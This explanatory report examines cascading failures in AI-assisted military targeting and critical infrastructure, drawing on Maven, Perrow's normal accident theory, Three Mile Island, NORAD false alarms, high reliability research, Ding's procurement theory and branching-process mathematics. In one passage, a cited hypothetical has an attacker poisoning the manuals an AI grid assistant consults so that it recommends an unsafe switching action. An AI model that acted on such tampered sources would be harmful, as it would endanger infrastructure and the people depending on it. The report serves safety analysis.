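# Cascading failures in military and critical systems that use AI

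## What a cascading failure is and where AI enters the system

In a cascading failure, one fault causes further faults in other parts of the system, so the total damage can far exceed that of the first fault. For example, when a line in an electricity grid fails, its load shifts to neighbouring lines, which then overload in turn. Armed forces and operators of civilian infrastructure are now adding artificial intelligence (AI) to systems that can fail this way. The software labels camera images, sorts data, recommends actions and sometimes carries them out, and other parts of the system depend on its output.

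Suppose a navy guards a harbour with cameras, a radar and several programs that share data. The camera software mislabels a fishing boat with a covered winch on its deck as a missile boat. A tracking program copies that label into the boat's track, the combat system's record of a detected object's position, motion and identity. Another program ranks tracks by danger and moves this one to the top of its list because it now counts as hostile and is close to a tanker. An operator with eleven other items waiting, and less than a minute for each, approves an attack.

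In this invented case, the only component fault is the camera software's wrong label for the boat. The wrong identity in the track, the wrong rank and the wrong approval all follow from that label, and together they make a cascade. The tracking and ranking programs worked as designed on the input they received, so an engineer who examined either one alone would find nothing to repair.

In a common-cause failure, several units fail at once from one shared cause, such as the same software defect. If every camera in the harbour runs the same software, all of them may mislabel the boat, so their agreement is only weak evidence that the label is correct. This differs from a cascade because no camera has made another fail, although the shared defect may well start a cascade further on.

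A system can also cause harm when no part of it fails. If the vessel had really been a missile boat, and the commander's settings had permitted an attack beside a crowded ferry, the deaths on the ferry would have resulted from the settings, and better cameras would not have prevented them. *Resilience Meets Autonomy* (Sharma and Pursiainen, 2026) argues that the most serious weaknesses of AI in critical infrastructure arise less from outright malfunction than from designs and interactions that do not allow for surprise. The paper bases this claim on the literature on safety and crises and does not count incidents.

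How far a fault spreads depends a good deal on how much time there is to absorb it. A traveller with two minutes between trains misses the second if the first runs three minutes late, but a traveller with half an hour still catches it. The half hour is slack, which means spare time, capacity or alternatives that let a system absorb a fault. The two-minute connection is an example of tight coupling, in which a change in one part quickly forces changes in others, with little time or room to intervene. The sociologist Charles Perrow made coupling one half of a well-known theory of accidents. In the harbour, slack might be a patrol boat that can go and look, or ten quiet minutes for the operator.

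### The targeting chain, step by step

The harbour example is a short version of the kill chain, the military term for the steps from detecting an object to striking it and assessing the result. This report calls it the targeting chain. The best-documented AI-assisted chain runs through the Maven Smart System, a platform that Palantir builds for the United States Department of Defense. Every US combatant command already used it in March 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026). *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports that a Pentagon official put the number of users at about 50,000 in January and more than 100,000 in September. The growth coincided with Operation Epic Fury, the US air and missile campaign against Iran that began on 28 February 2026. US forces used Maven to help strike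 13,000 targets in 38 days of that campaign.

The chain begins with object detection. Computer-vision models search satellite images and live drone video and put a yellow box around anything that resembles a target, and analysts confirm or reject the label. The volume of imagery helps explain why the military wants this. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites a commercial satellite company's 2022 estimate that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of its imagery.

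The next step is track correlation, in which the system decides whether a new detection is a new object or one it already follows. A mistake at this step can give one object the history or identity of another. In air defence, part of the evidence comes from identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment, which queries aircraft electronically so that friendly ones can identify themselves. Public descriptions do not show clearly how much of the matching in Maven relies on AI. Robots that map unfamiliar surroundings face the same difficulty, because they have to match what they observe to stored landmarks. Sharma and Pursiainen note that wrong matches can ruin both the map and the robot's estimate of its own position.

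Data fusion combines detections and tracks with radar signals, intercepted communications, documents and other data in a single picture. US Central Command's installation of Maven drew on 179 data sources in 2024. Staff used to assemble this material by hand, sometimes from printouts, and the first director of Project Maven recalled that this left them about 3 percent of their time for analysis. But fusion passes on old information along with new. Klare (2026) reports in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that Central Command's preliminary assessment of the strike on a school in Minab, Iran, pointed to outdated intelligence maps. AI's role in that strike remains unclear.

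Maven can use the fused data to list targets of a chosen kind, such as missile batteries or senior commanders, and rank them by strategic importance. The director of the US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency said in March 2026 that the system can generate 1,000 targeting recommendations an hour, according to the technology site Tom's Hardware. That is one every 3.6 seconds, too many for one person to examine, though a large staff could divide the work.

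Weapon pairing matches a target to the means of striking it. In Maven, an algorithm proposes and ranks the available aircraft or other strike assets, and the user compares them by time to strike, distance and fuel. The user then selects one and orders the strike from the same screen.

Terminal guidance steers the weapon in the last part of its flight. Earlier versions of the Switchblade 600, a US drone that flies into its target, could keep pursuing a target an operator had selected even after the data link failed, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026). In Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's June 2025 attack on airfields deep in Russia, operators picked the target groups on their screens, and the drones could correct their course and pick out targets by onboard vision if they lost the radio signal. Without a link, nobody can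 call the weapon back, so operators lose any remaining chance to correct an earlier mistake.

Damage assessment is the last step. Users watch the effects of a strike through the same sensor feeds, and the software can process damage reports and produce new target lists within minutes, as Klare describes. This turns the chain into a loop, so a false report that a launcher survived could put the same site back at the top of the list.

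The published gains are in speed and staffing. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven and roughly 20 people to match the performance of a targeting cell that had more than 2,000 people in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, has said that the work used to require eight or nine separate systems, with people moving detections from one to the next by hand. Ending those transfers saves time and prevents copying errors, but it also removes chances for someone to notice that a detection looks odd.

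CSIS says Maven can speed up decisions without losing rigour, but staff numbers and strike rates do not measure how many targets were correct. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), written for Airwars, a group that records civilian casualties, examined early US experiments with AI in Somalia and found no evidence that it reduced harm. Civilian harm rose when the technology was introduced, but this alone does not show that the technology caused the increase.

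### Kinds of automation

How an automated system's software arrives at an output is easy to confuse with whether a person decides before that output takes effect.

Aegis, the US Navy's shipborne combat system, and Patriot, the US Army's air and missile defence system, date from the 1980s and follow written rules that specify how to respond when an object meets certain conditions. Operators can set either system to engage incoming missiles and aircraft automatically. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) classes these rule sets as an earlier form of AI. The same input gives the same output, and engineers can trace why, as ARI, an AI policy advocacy group, stresses in a 2026 paper addressed to Congress. Tragic accidents have still happened with such systems. These accidents are strong evidence about automation and its supervision, but they apply to newer AI only by analogy.

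A learned component is a part of a system, such as Maven's image models, whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from written rules. The typical weakness of learned components is distribution shift, a difference between the conditions in training and the conditions in use. ARI gives the example of a model trained on overhead images of Houston, which would do poorly on landscapes in Russia or Germany and could give the operator confident wrong answers without any warning. Joseph Chapa, a former officer who studies military ethics, told a congressional hearing in September 2026 that small changes in the input to a statistical system can produce substantially different outputs (Oliverio 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

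Language-model agents are a newer addition. A language model is a learned component trained on very large amounts of text and code, and an agent is a language model with access to tools and data that let it carry out several steps of a task. Palantir has shown agents that take in detections from drone sensors and recommend what to do next. These are vendor demonstrations, so they are better evidence of what the product can do than of how units use it daily. Press reports also describe the US military using Anthropic's model Claude through Maven in the war with Iran.

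Claude was for a time the only such model in Maven. After the Pentagon and Anthropic fell out in early 2026 over limits on Claude's use, a senior defence official complained that the department had been "single-threaded on one vendor", meaning that the model was hard to replace. Dependence on one model also makes a common-cause failure possible, since every unit that relies on it shares its defects.

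Maven as a whole is a decision-support system: software that sorts data and recommends actions, leaving the decision to a person. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco put Ukraine's Delta and Israel's Gospel and Lavender in the same category. They list six functions of such a system: taking in data, generating insights from it, letting users build their own displays, automating steps in carrying out a decision, sharing a common body of knowledge, and connecting directly to existing systems. The direct connections spare staff from entering information again, but they also let a wrong entry pass directly into the next system.

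An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. The Pentagon calls a weapon semi-autonomous if it engages only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. It places operator-supervised weapons between the two. These can act alone while a person watches and can intervene. Writers often say the person is "in the loop" when the weapon needs approval and "on the loop" when the person only supervises.

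The same machine can fall into more than one class. Anduril's Altius drones can reportedly complete a whole mission by themselves, but the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still made the final decision to engage. The Russian V2U drone, which appeared in February 2025, can reportedly find, select and attack a target without an operator, and Ukrainian intelligence described it as autonomous. A weapon can also be autonomous without machine learning. Israel's Harpy drone has homed in on radar emitters since the early 1990s and arguably meets the Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon.

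Just Security interprets the Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapons to mean that the United States does not currently authorise fully autonomous offensive weapons, though no official statement confirms this. In 2026 the White House told the Pentagon to review the directive within 90 days. In April the Pentagon approved a new targeting doctrine that gives AI a larger role in designating targets, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by Amoussou (2026) in *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire*. A House bill would instead extend the directive's limits to mission planning and target selection, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. A proposed Autonomous Warfare Command was still taking shape in December, when Vincent (2026) reported on its deadlines in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term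 deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*.

### Power grids, markets and computing services

There is good evidence that civilian systems use AI, but much less about what it controls. *SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026), a review from Australia's national science agency, states that operators increasingly deploy large general-purpose models in sectors including energy, communications and financial services.

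In energy, AI is mostly used for inspection and advice. Drones and robots examine transmission towers and offshore wind farms, and software looks for faults and predicts when equipment will need repair. Sharma and Pursiainen also mention balancing a grid's load within milliseconds as a task for AI with no person in the loop, because people are too slow for it. Their example illustrates where full automation would fit, but does not show that a grid operator has given the task to a learned component. Conventional protective equipment has long acted at such speeds by following fixed rules.

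Thapa and colleagues describe how an AI system that only gives advice might still start a cascade. In their hypothetical scenario, a grid company uses an AI assistant that consults manuals and maintenance notes. An attacker tampers with one of those sources, and the assistant recommends a switching action that is unsafe but looks routine. A tired operator accepts it. The action puts stress on neighbouring systems, while other tools reuse the same false information and delay the repair. This follows the same pattern as the harbour example, with a document in place of the camera.

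Automated programs have traded in financial markets for decades without a person approving each order, some using fixed rules and some using learned models. Computing services also depend on automatic controllers, many of them rule-based, to restart failed servers and redirect traffic. It is harder to establish how much authority language-model agents now have over live orders or servers, because knowing that a sector uses AI is not enough to determine which controls the AI can operate. Official inventories probably also miss some AI use, since staff may use public chatbots for troubleshooting or code without approval, which Thapa and colleagues call shadow AI.

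The same review points out that organisations with no physical link may still depend on the same model, cloud provider or update channel, which a map of cables and pipes would not show. A defective update could then reach a bank and an electricity company on the same day.

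## Complexity and tight coupling as causes of accidents

Hidden connections, such as an AI model that a bank shares with an electricity company, add to interactive complexity, which is the degree to which parts of a system can affect each other in ways that designers and operators did not foresee. Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that a system with both interactive complexity and tight coupling will eventually have a serious accident, however hard people try to prevent it. He called this a normal accident, or system accident. It is "normal" because it follows from the nature of the system, though such accidents may be very rare.

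*Accidents, Normal* (Perrow, 2001), a later summary of the theory, lists features that distinguish linear systems from complex ones. In a linear system, parts affect each other in an expected sequence. If an assembly line stops halfway along, the later stations run out of work, and the reason is obvious. In a complex system such as a chemical plant, waste heat from one stage may warm another, so a fault can spread between stages that seem unrelated. Other signs of complexity are subsystems that sit close together or share a component, feedback loops, controls that interact, and instruments that measure a condition only indirectly.

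In a tightly coupled system, steps cannot wait, their order is fixed, only one method reaches the goal, and the only spares or buffers are those the designers built in. People in a loosely coupled system can improvise. A university, for example, can find a substitute for an absent lecturer or reverse a bad decision the following term.

Perrow's chart combines the two dimensions. These are some of the examples in each quarter:

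| | Linear interactions | Complex interactions |
|---|---|---|
| **Tight coupling** | Dams, power grids, rail transport | Nuclear plants, chemical plants, aircraft, space missions, military early warning |
| **Loose coupling** | Assembly lines, most manufacturing, the post office | Universities, research firms, government agencies with many goals |

Power grids are a standard example of cascading failure even though they are on the linear side, because a cascade needs only tight coupling, not complex interactions. When a dam breaks, the damage spreads quickly, but the cause is easy to understand. Similarly, the mislabelled fishing boat in the harbour example caused trouble along a single chain of programs. Perrow calls such events component failure accidents. He considers them preventable and far more common than normal accidents, in which several failures interact in a way that nobody anticipated.

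### Three Mile Island

The theory grew out of the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979. Shortly after 4 a.m., the pumps that fed water to the steam generators stopped. At first the plant responded as its designers intended. The turbine shut down within two seconds. With no fresh water to carry heat away, the reactor's coolant heated up and expanded, so a relief valve opened to let off pressure. Eight seconds after the pumps stopped, control rods dropped into the core and ended the chain reaction.

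At 13 seconds the pressure had fallen far enough for the relief valve to close, but it stuck open and coolant kept escaping. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (1979) found that the light on the control panel showed only that the system had sent the valve a signal to close. The operators took the light to mean that the valve had closed.

One second later, an operator saw that emergency pumps were running to supply the steam generators. He missed two lights showing that valves on the pumps' pipes were closed. A yellow maintenance tag hid one of the lights. The crew took 8 minutes to discover the closed valves and open them. The delay made no significant difference to the outcome, but it distracted the crew from the leak.

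Two minutes into the accident, other emergency pumps began to inject about 1,000 gallons of water a minute into the reactor. The crew soon cut this to less than 100. They had learned in training never to let the cooling system fill completely, and their gauge showed the water level rising. The level kept rising because steam bubbles forming in the reactor pushed water into the tank where the gauge measured it, so an accurate reading of the tank was misleading about the core. More than 100 alarms went off in the early stages, and the operators had no way to silence the unimportant ones.

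Someone closed a backup valve after about 2 hours and 20 minutes. Perrow credits a new arrival with the idea, but one operator testified that the crew could not think of anything else to try. By then much of the core could not be saved. According to the commission, the core would have survived even with the valve stuck open if the crew had left the emergency water running.

Perrow counts four failures, three of which had happened before, and argues that the crew could easily have dealt with any one of them on its own. The timings suggest that complexity did more harm here than tight coupling. Nobody could have intervened in the first seconds, but after that the operators had time to close the backup valve and saw no reason to.

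In September 1977 the same type of valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant, where operators also wrongly interfered with the emergency injection. That reactor was running at only 9 percent power, and the crew closed the backup valve after about 20 minutes. An engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, which had supplied both reactors, warned in an internal memorandum that the same event at full power might well have uncovered the core. The commission found that neither the company nor the regulator had passed the lesson on to other plants.

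Specialists had broadly foreseen the founding example of a normal accident. Perrow's general argument weakens this kind of hindsight. He points out that investigators blame the conditions they find after an accident, but nobody examines the plants that had the same conditions and ran without trouble.

### Central control and local judgement

Perrow thought that complexity and tight coupling make conflicting demands on management. Tightly coupled systems need central authority, because the response has to be immediate and coordinated, and only people at the top can see the state of the whole system. Complex interactions call for local discretion, because the operator beside the equipment has the best chance of working out what a strange reading means. It is difficult to train the same people both to follow a procedure immediately and to question it. Perrow found that risky systems usually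 erred towards central control, though he granted that quick central responses had advantages. He saw no clear way to resolve the conflict except a thorough redesign that would make the system less efficient.

The political scientist Scott Sagan tested this argument on the US nuclear command, where it seemed most likely to fail. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), he used formerly classified archives to reconstruct accidents and close calls, and compared them with the predictions of Perrow's normal accident theory and its more optimistic rival, high reliability theory. He found that normal accident theory fitted better. According to Perrow, Sagan also strengthened the theory by showing how organisations under uncertainty connect problems and solutions almost at random, and how the interests of groups inside them hinder learning from accidents.

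One of the close calls happened on 9 November 1979. Screens at NORAD, the joint US and Canadian command that watches for missile attacks, showed 1,400 Soviet missiles approaching North America, according to the National Security Archive. The same false warning appeared at the headquarters of the US bomber and missile forces and in the Pentagon's command centre. The Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) recounts that ten fighters took off, and that the aircraft from which the president would command a nuclear war took off without him.

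Newspapers reported at the time that someone had caused the false alarm by loading a training tape by mistake, and the Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* repeats that explanation. The National Security Archive calls it a distortion and says that test software simulating a Soviet attack somehow fed the live warning display. NORAD's commander, Hartinger (1980), told the Air Force that months of tests had failed to reproduce the fault, and left open whether a person, a computer or both had caused it. The Archive also links this alarm to the phone call that woke the national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, but Kimball (2019) links the call to another alarm on 3 June 1980.

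Sagan read the false alarms as normal accidents, and the November alarm has the features of one. Nobody had expected a path from the test software to the live display, and the false picture reached other command centres before anyone could check it. But *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by Congress's auditors, the General Accounting Office (GAO), attributes NORAD's troubles to poor management and an attempt to adapt inadequate computers to the task. The GAO had warned the Air Force about these problems, but the Air Force accepted the deficient system in September 1979, two months before the alarm. Since nobody established the exact fault, it is unclear from the record whether the alarm resulted from an unforeseeable interaction or from bad purchasing.

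NORAD's remedy makes sense on either account. Hartinger wanted to move testing to a separate facility, which would cut its connection to the operational computers. When a faulty chip apparently caused more false alarms in June 1980, bomber crews started their engines, but NORAD launched no fighters. Commanders called off the alert because satellites and radars showed nothing unusual. Harold Brown, the secretary of defense, was reassured by such "human safeguards". Sagan was less reassured, because the response to the same alarm might have escalated further during a crisis or a Soviet missile test. Close calls are hard to interpret because each one shows both that the system can produce a grave error and that something stopped it.

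### Autonomous weapons and AI

In a 2014 talk, John Borrie of the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research applied the idea that complexity and tight coupling cause accidents to autonomous weapons. *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016) developed it at length. Scharre treats control over an autonomous system as the operator's ability to predict what it will do and to correct it when it does something else. Complexity makes prediction harder, and tight coupling leaves less time for correction. The possible damage depends on how dangerous the task is and how long the system can keep failing before someone stops it. A weapon that waits for approval before each shot gives the operator a chance to stop it after the first mistake, but one that needs no approval could keep attacking the wrong targets until it runs out of ammunition.

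Scharre also notes that everyone who works at a nuclear plant wants it to run safely, while an army faces an enemy who looks for weaknesses, sends false data and forces faster decisions. He cites the 2003 incidents in which US Patriot batteries shot down friendly aircraft as military examples of normal accidents.

Part of his argument is that even a very unlikely accident becomes almost certain if a force is large and busy enough. If every use of a weapon carries the same independent probability *p* of an accident, the probability of at least one accident in *n* uses is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a *p* of 1 in 10,000, this is about 18 percent after 2,000 uses, 63 percent after 10,000 and more than 99 percent after 50,000.

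However, the formula holds for any hazard, including a simple mechanical one, so it does not specifically support Perrow's theory. His theory adds that, in a complex system, nobody can work out *p* in advance, and extra safeguards may fail to reduce it. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (Williams, 2021) reports an argument by Shrivastava and colleagues that an accident's inevitability is "immaterial for practical purposes" when the likely wait is much longer than the system's working life.

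*Normal Accidents* has become a common reference in work on AI safety. The 2023 essay *Artificial Intelligence Accidents Waiting to Happen?* argues that AI systems are already highly complex and will become tightly coupled as different algorithms begin to interact directly, so a normal accident will eventually happen. Williams turns the theory into a checklist that rates an AI application on its coupling and complexity, the delay before harm, how well people can observe the system, how attentive they are and whether they can correct it. The worked examples, a robot vacuum cleaner, Microsoft's chatbot Tay and the fictional computer HAL 9000, show that someone can apply the ratings before an accident, but they do not test whether high ratings predict one.

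A learned component fits the complex side of Perrow's list fairly well, since even its engineers only partly understand how it reaches an output. How tightly it is coupled depends on what people connect it to. An image model is loosely coupled if an analyst reviews its labels the next day, but tightly coupled if those labels go straight into a list of targets that a commander must approve within a minute.

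### Organisations that rarely fail

In the 1980s Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts of the University of California, Berkeley, asked why some organisations do dangerous work every day and almost never have a disaster. They studied the US Navy's nuclear-powered aircraft carriers, air traffic control and a Californian nuclear plant, which they called high reliability organisations.

Their best evidence came from aircraft carriers. The Navy has a strict chain of command, yet the lowest-ranking sailor on deck can abort a landing. At least three people control the setting of the arresting gear, which stops the aircraft, and an officer supervises them. Whoever notices a problem is responsible for it until they solve it or find someone who can. Long training and a shared commitment to safety help people act consistently even when they act alone. This offers an answer to Perrow's dilemma,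 because an organisation can centralise its goals and training while leaving urgent decisions to the person on the spot. If carriers can do this, the structure of a technology does not alone determine whether accidents happen.

Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, reply that the Berkeley group studied easier systems than it thought. Air traffic control divides the sky into sectors with few connections and keeps aircraft far enough apart for controllers to correct mistakes. A carrier can delay or divert its aircraft, especially in peacetime, when the researchers were aboard and safety had few competing goals. The sailor can stop a landing but cannot order one. Dulac and colleagues add that carrier landings have a fairly high accident rate compared with many other risky activities, and that they could find no statistics comparing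 peacetime with combat.

Shrivastava and colleagues tried to reconcile Perrow's theory with high reliability research by looking at how organisations change over time. Williams explains that they borrowed the idea of practical drift from Scott Snook, who had studied why US fighters shot down two friendly helicopters over northern Iraq in 1994. People gradually find local ways of working that depart from written procedure, and this loosens the coupling between units. Nothing goes wrong for years, until an unusual event requires close coordination and the units no longer know what to expect from each other. High reliability research describes how organisations resist this drift, while Perrow's theory describes the accidents that may follow if they don't.

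The dispute over carriers also shows how hard it is to test Perrow's theory. The Berkeley group considered carriers complex and tightly coupled, Dulac and colleagues consider them neither, and no agreed scale exists to settle the disagreement. Perrow placed systems on his chart by judgement. If an analyst can rate a system as more complex after an accident and less complex after a long safe period, no safety record could be evidence against the theory.

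A system's position on Perrow's chart can also change. Perrow says that separation rules and narrow routes loosened the coupling of air traffic control, and that almost all systems that began in the dangerous quarter of the chart have become safer. He also concedes that the Challenger, Bhopal, Chernobyl and Exxon Valdez disasters were not normal accidents, because designers, managers and workers made large, avoidable mistakes in each. These concessions are reasonable, but they leave few major disasters for the theory to explain.

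### Safety as a problem of control

Dulac and colleagues accept that complexity and tight coupling raise risk, but deny that they make accidents unavoidable. They argue that Perrow considered only one engineering remedy, adding spare components and safety devices. They agree that this can backfire. In 1966, a piece of zirconium added to a Michigan reactor as an extra safety feature broke off and blocked the coolant, and the core partly melted. But designers can also remove a hazard, separate subsystems, or fit interlocks, which prevent an action until conditions are safe. Several of these measures make a system simpler. Engineers can also limit the harm from accidents without foreseeing every cause, for example by providing lifeboats.

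Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, treats safety as a property of the whole system. In her view, an accident shows that the people, rules and machines controlling the system did not keep its behaviour within safe limits, which can happen even when every part is reliable. When the Mars Polar Lander extended its legs during descent, the movement produced false signals. The software treated them as a landing, as its specification required, and shut down the engines too early. Dulac and colleagues point out that the legs and the software both worked correctly. A second copy of the software would not have prevented the error, because it would have responded to the signals in the same way.

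This is more useful to a designer than Perrow's conclusion because it leads to specific questions about who or what controls each hazard. Leveson's method for asking them is System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). STPA does not fully remove Perrow's difficulty, since analysts can set limits only on dangers they have thought of, at least in general terms. Another drawback is that simpler designs with looser coupling often do less or work more slowly, and a navy under missile attack may not accept the delay.

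### Accidents that begin in procurement

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding thinks that both older schools start too late. Ding (2024), in *Machine Failing*, argues that many accidents with military software begin years before anyone uses it, when officials write the contract and engineers settle the requirements. The US military has traditionally bought software by the "waterfall" method, in which specification, design, development, testing and deployment follow in order. Soldiers and sailors try the product near the end, when changes are expensive. They may then find that the display is confusing or that the designers never considered how they would use it, and the military puts it into service anyway. Ding calls this software development lifecycle theory and compares it with the other accounts as follows:

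| | Software development lifecycle | High reliability organisations | Normal accidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Main actors** | Contractors and senior procurement officials | Military units that operate the software | Military units that operate the software |
| **Decisive period** | Contract and requirements, often a decade or more earlier | Training and operations once the system is in service | System design, together with operations once it is in service |
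| **Meaning of software failure** | Developers did not take in users' feedback | Operators lack the training to manage the software | Software adds complexity and tightens coupling |
| **Trigger of the accident** | Predictable problems that nobody fixed | Mistakes that grow because operators do not maintain safety | New and unexpected interactions between parts |

In the 1991 Gulf War, a Patriot battery failed to intercept an Iraqi missile, which hit a barracks at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 American soldiers. A timing error in the battery's software made its tracking less precise the longer the computer ran. Specialists had already written a correction, but gave it low priority because they did not expect soldiers to run the computer for so long without restarting it. Ding concludes that this was not a normal accident, because people understood the cause, and that a better safety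 culture in the Army would not have prevented it.

His full case studies include the Patriot shootdowns of 2003 and the USS Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. In each, he looks for evidence that only his theory predicts, such as a known flaw that did not add to the system's complexity and that more training would not have fixed. He also asks whether poor development caused the complexity or operator confusion that the other theories emphasise.

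The USS John S. McCain fits Ding's account well. In August 2017 the destroyer turned suddenly into the path of an oil tanker near the Strait of Malacca, and ten sailors died. Its captain had switched the navigation system to backup mode, which allowed several stations on the ship to take over the steering, and the crew lost track of which station controlled which propeller. Sailors had disliked the touch-screen controls from the start and often disabled them. The people modernising the system had not consulted the Navy's own experts on human factors. In a Navy survey after the collision, crews overwhelmingly preferred mechanical controls. Ding acknowledges that needless complexity, crowded waters, tiredness and poor training also contributed. One of the Patriot shootdowns fits his account less well, because two radars following the same aircraft could produce false missile tracks, an interaction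 that would have been difficult to discover during development.

Ding contrasts this with the evacuation of Kabul in August 2021. The US Air Force planned the flights with software from Kessel Run, its own software unit, which builds programs in short cycles and tests them with users throughout. More than 120,000 people left on the airlift, and the military directed 2,627 flights, far more than the software's designers had expected. When the program had trouble loading, the team deployed several fixes within 12 hours. Engineers tested each change on a separate copy first, while liaison officers told them what the planners needed.

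This result is encouraging, but it comes from only one mission. As Ding acknowledges, a mistake would probably have left an aircraft without fuel support or sent it to the wrong country, which is much less serious than a missile launch. The success also fits the rival theories better than he suggests. The engineers could act at once on what users told them, much like a high reliability organisation, and the separate copy provided slack.

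### Evidence that would separate the accounts

Much of the disagreement persists because researchers usually start from a known accident and work backwards, which lets them find support for any theory. According to Dulac and colleagues, the Space Shuttle flew with more than 3,000 waivers for unresolved problems at any one time. When known flaws are that common, finding one after an accident is weak evidence that it caused the accident. Testing Ding's theory requires counting similar flaws in systems that never had an accident, a comparison Perrow found missing from accident investigations.

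One fair test of Perrow's theory would have independent raters score systems for complexity and tight coupling from their design documents, without knowing their safety records. The raters could assess how long each step can be delayed, how many other ways there are to do it, and how many subsystems share a component. If high-scoring systems then had no more accidents per hour of use than equally hazardous low-scoring systems, the result would cast serious doubt on the theory.

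Testing the claims of high reliability research requires comparing organisations that run the same equipment. Large and lasting differences in accident rates between sister ships, or between reactors of the same model, would show that management matters more than Perrow allowed. Leveson's approach would gain support if analysts could identify the dangerous interaction from a system's design alone, without knowing about the accident.

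The US Navy is moving its Aegis combat system towards continuous software development, which may soon provide a useful test case. The system will remain complex and fast, but if Ding's theory is right, accidents and close calls should become rarer as crews' complaints reach programmers sooner. If frequent updates instead introduce new, unexpected faults, Perrow's theory will look stronger.

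## How one fault spreads: the mathematics of cascades

Perrow rated coupling and complexity by judgement, but engineers who study power grids have tried to measure how readily failures spread. Their basic quantity is the branching ratio, λ, the average number of further failures that each failure directly causes. In *A branching process approximation to cascading load-dependent system failure*, Dobson, Carreras and Newman (2004) took this ratio from a part of probability theory that others had long applied to family trees and epidemics. They count a power line as failed once protective equipment switches it off, even if the line is undamaged.

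In the branching model, a cascade moves in stages. One component fails at stage 0 and causes a random number of failures at stage 1, with an average of λ. Each of those independently causes more failures at the same average rate, so stage 2 has λ² failures on average and stage 3 has λ³. If λ is below 1, the expected total is:

1 + λ + λ² + λ³ + … = 1/(1 − λ)

One initial failure therefore leads on average to 2 failures in all when λ is 0.5, to 10 when λ is 0.9 and to 50 when λ is 0.98. The total is proportional to the number of components that the initial disturbance knocks out. When λ reaches 1 the sum has no limit, although a real cascade has to stop once every component has failed.

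The expected total is very sensitive to λ when λ is close to 1. If engineers measure λ as 0.90, give or take 0.05, the expected total could be from about 7 to 20. Lowering λ from 0.95 to 0.90 prevents ten failures per incident on average, while lowering it from 0.50 to 0.45 prevents about 0.2.

### Why the average says little about the worst case

Even an exact value of λ gives only the average, and few cascades are close to it. Suppose that the number of failures each failure causes follows a Poisson distribution, the standard choice for counts of rare, independent events. The probability that a cascade has exactly *r* failures in all is then:

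P(*r*) = (*r*λ)^(*r*−1) · e^(−*r*λ) / *r*!

For a λ of 0.9, this gives a 41 percent chance that the first failure causes no others, and more than half of all cascades end with one or two failures. But roughly 1 in 60 reaches 100 or more failures. An operator could see dozens of harmless incidents and conclude, wrongly, that the system always contains its faults.

When λ equals 1, the probability of a cascade of size *r* falls off only as *r*^(−3/2) for large *r*. This distribution is heavy-tailed, meaning that very large cascades are rare but much more likely than under a bell curve. About 8 percent of cascades reach 100 failures and about 0.8 percent reach 10,000, so a cascade a hundred times larger is only ten times rarer. Under mild conditions, the same exponent holds for distributions other than the Poisson. Dobson and colleagues define risk as probability times cost, and point out that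 if the cost of a cascade grows faster than the 3/2 power of its size, the rare large cascades carry more risk than the common small ones.

Fifteen years of North American blackout records show a heavy tail, with an exponent between −2 and −1. In *Complex Systems Analysis of Series of Blackouts*, Dobson, Carreras and colleagues consider this consistent with a grid that operates near the critical point. The heavy tail suggests that λ is near 1 but does not establish it, because other processes can also produce heavy tails.

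### When load moves from one line to the next

The branching model leaves out the reason why one failure causes another. In a power grid, a common reason is that the load of a failed line moves to other lines. Take four identical lines, A to D, that together carry 300 megawatts (MW) to a town. Line B disconnects above 90 MW, line C above 140 and line D above 200. In normal operation each carries 75 MW, and then line A fails:

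| Lines still working | Load on each | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D | 75 MW | All lines are within their limits |
| B, C, D | 100 MW | B exceeds 90 MW and disconnects |
| C, D | 150 MW | C exceeds 140 MW and disconnects |
| D | 300 MW | D exceeds 200 MW and disconnects |

The town loses all its power, even though line D could carry more than twice its normal load, because the cascade began at the weakest line. If B's limit had been 105 MW, the cascade would have stopped after the first failure. It would also have stopped if the town had been drawing only 260 MW, since each remaining line would then have carried about 87 MW.

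Motter and Lai's *Cascade-based attacks on complex networks* extends this idea to networks with thousands of nodes. The paper assumes that traffic between every pair of nodes takes the shortest path, and defines a node's load *L* as the number of these paths that pass through it. Each node has a capacity of (1 + α)*L*, so α is its spare capacity as a share of its normal load. When a node fails, the shortest paths change, any node whose new load exceeds its capacity also fails, and the paths change again.

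In simulated networks of about 5,000 nodes where a few nodes carried most of the traffic, removing one of the busiest nodes disabled or cut off more than 3,000 others, even when every node had 20 percent spare capacity. Removing a random node rarely did much damage, because most nodes carry little traffic. Networks whose nodes all had the same number of links suffered no cascades, even with as little as 5 percent spare capacity. Long experience of random breakdowns may therefore be poor evidence of how a network would respond to an enemy who picks the target.

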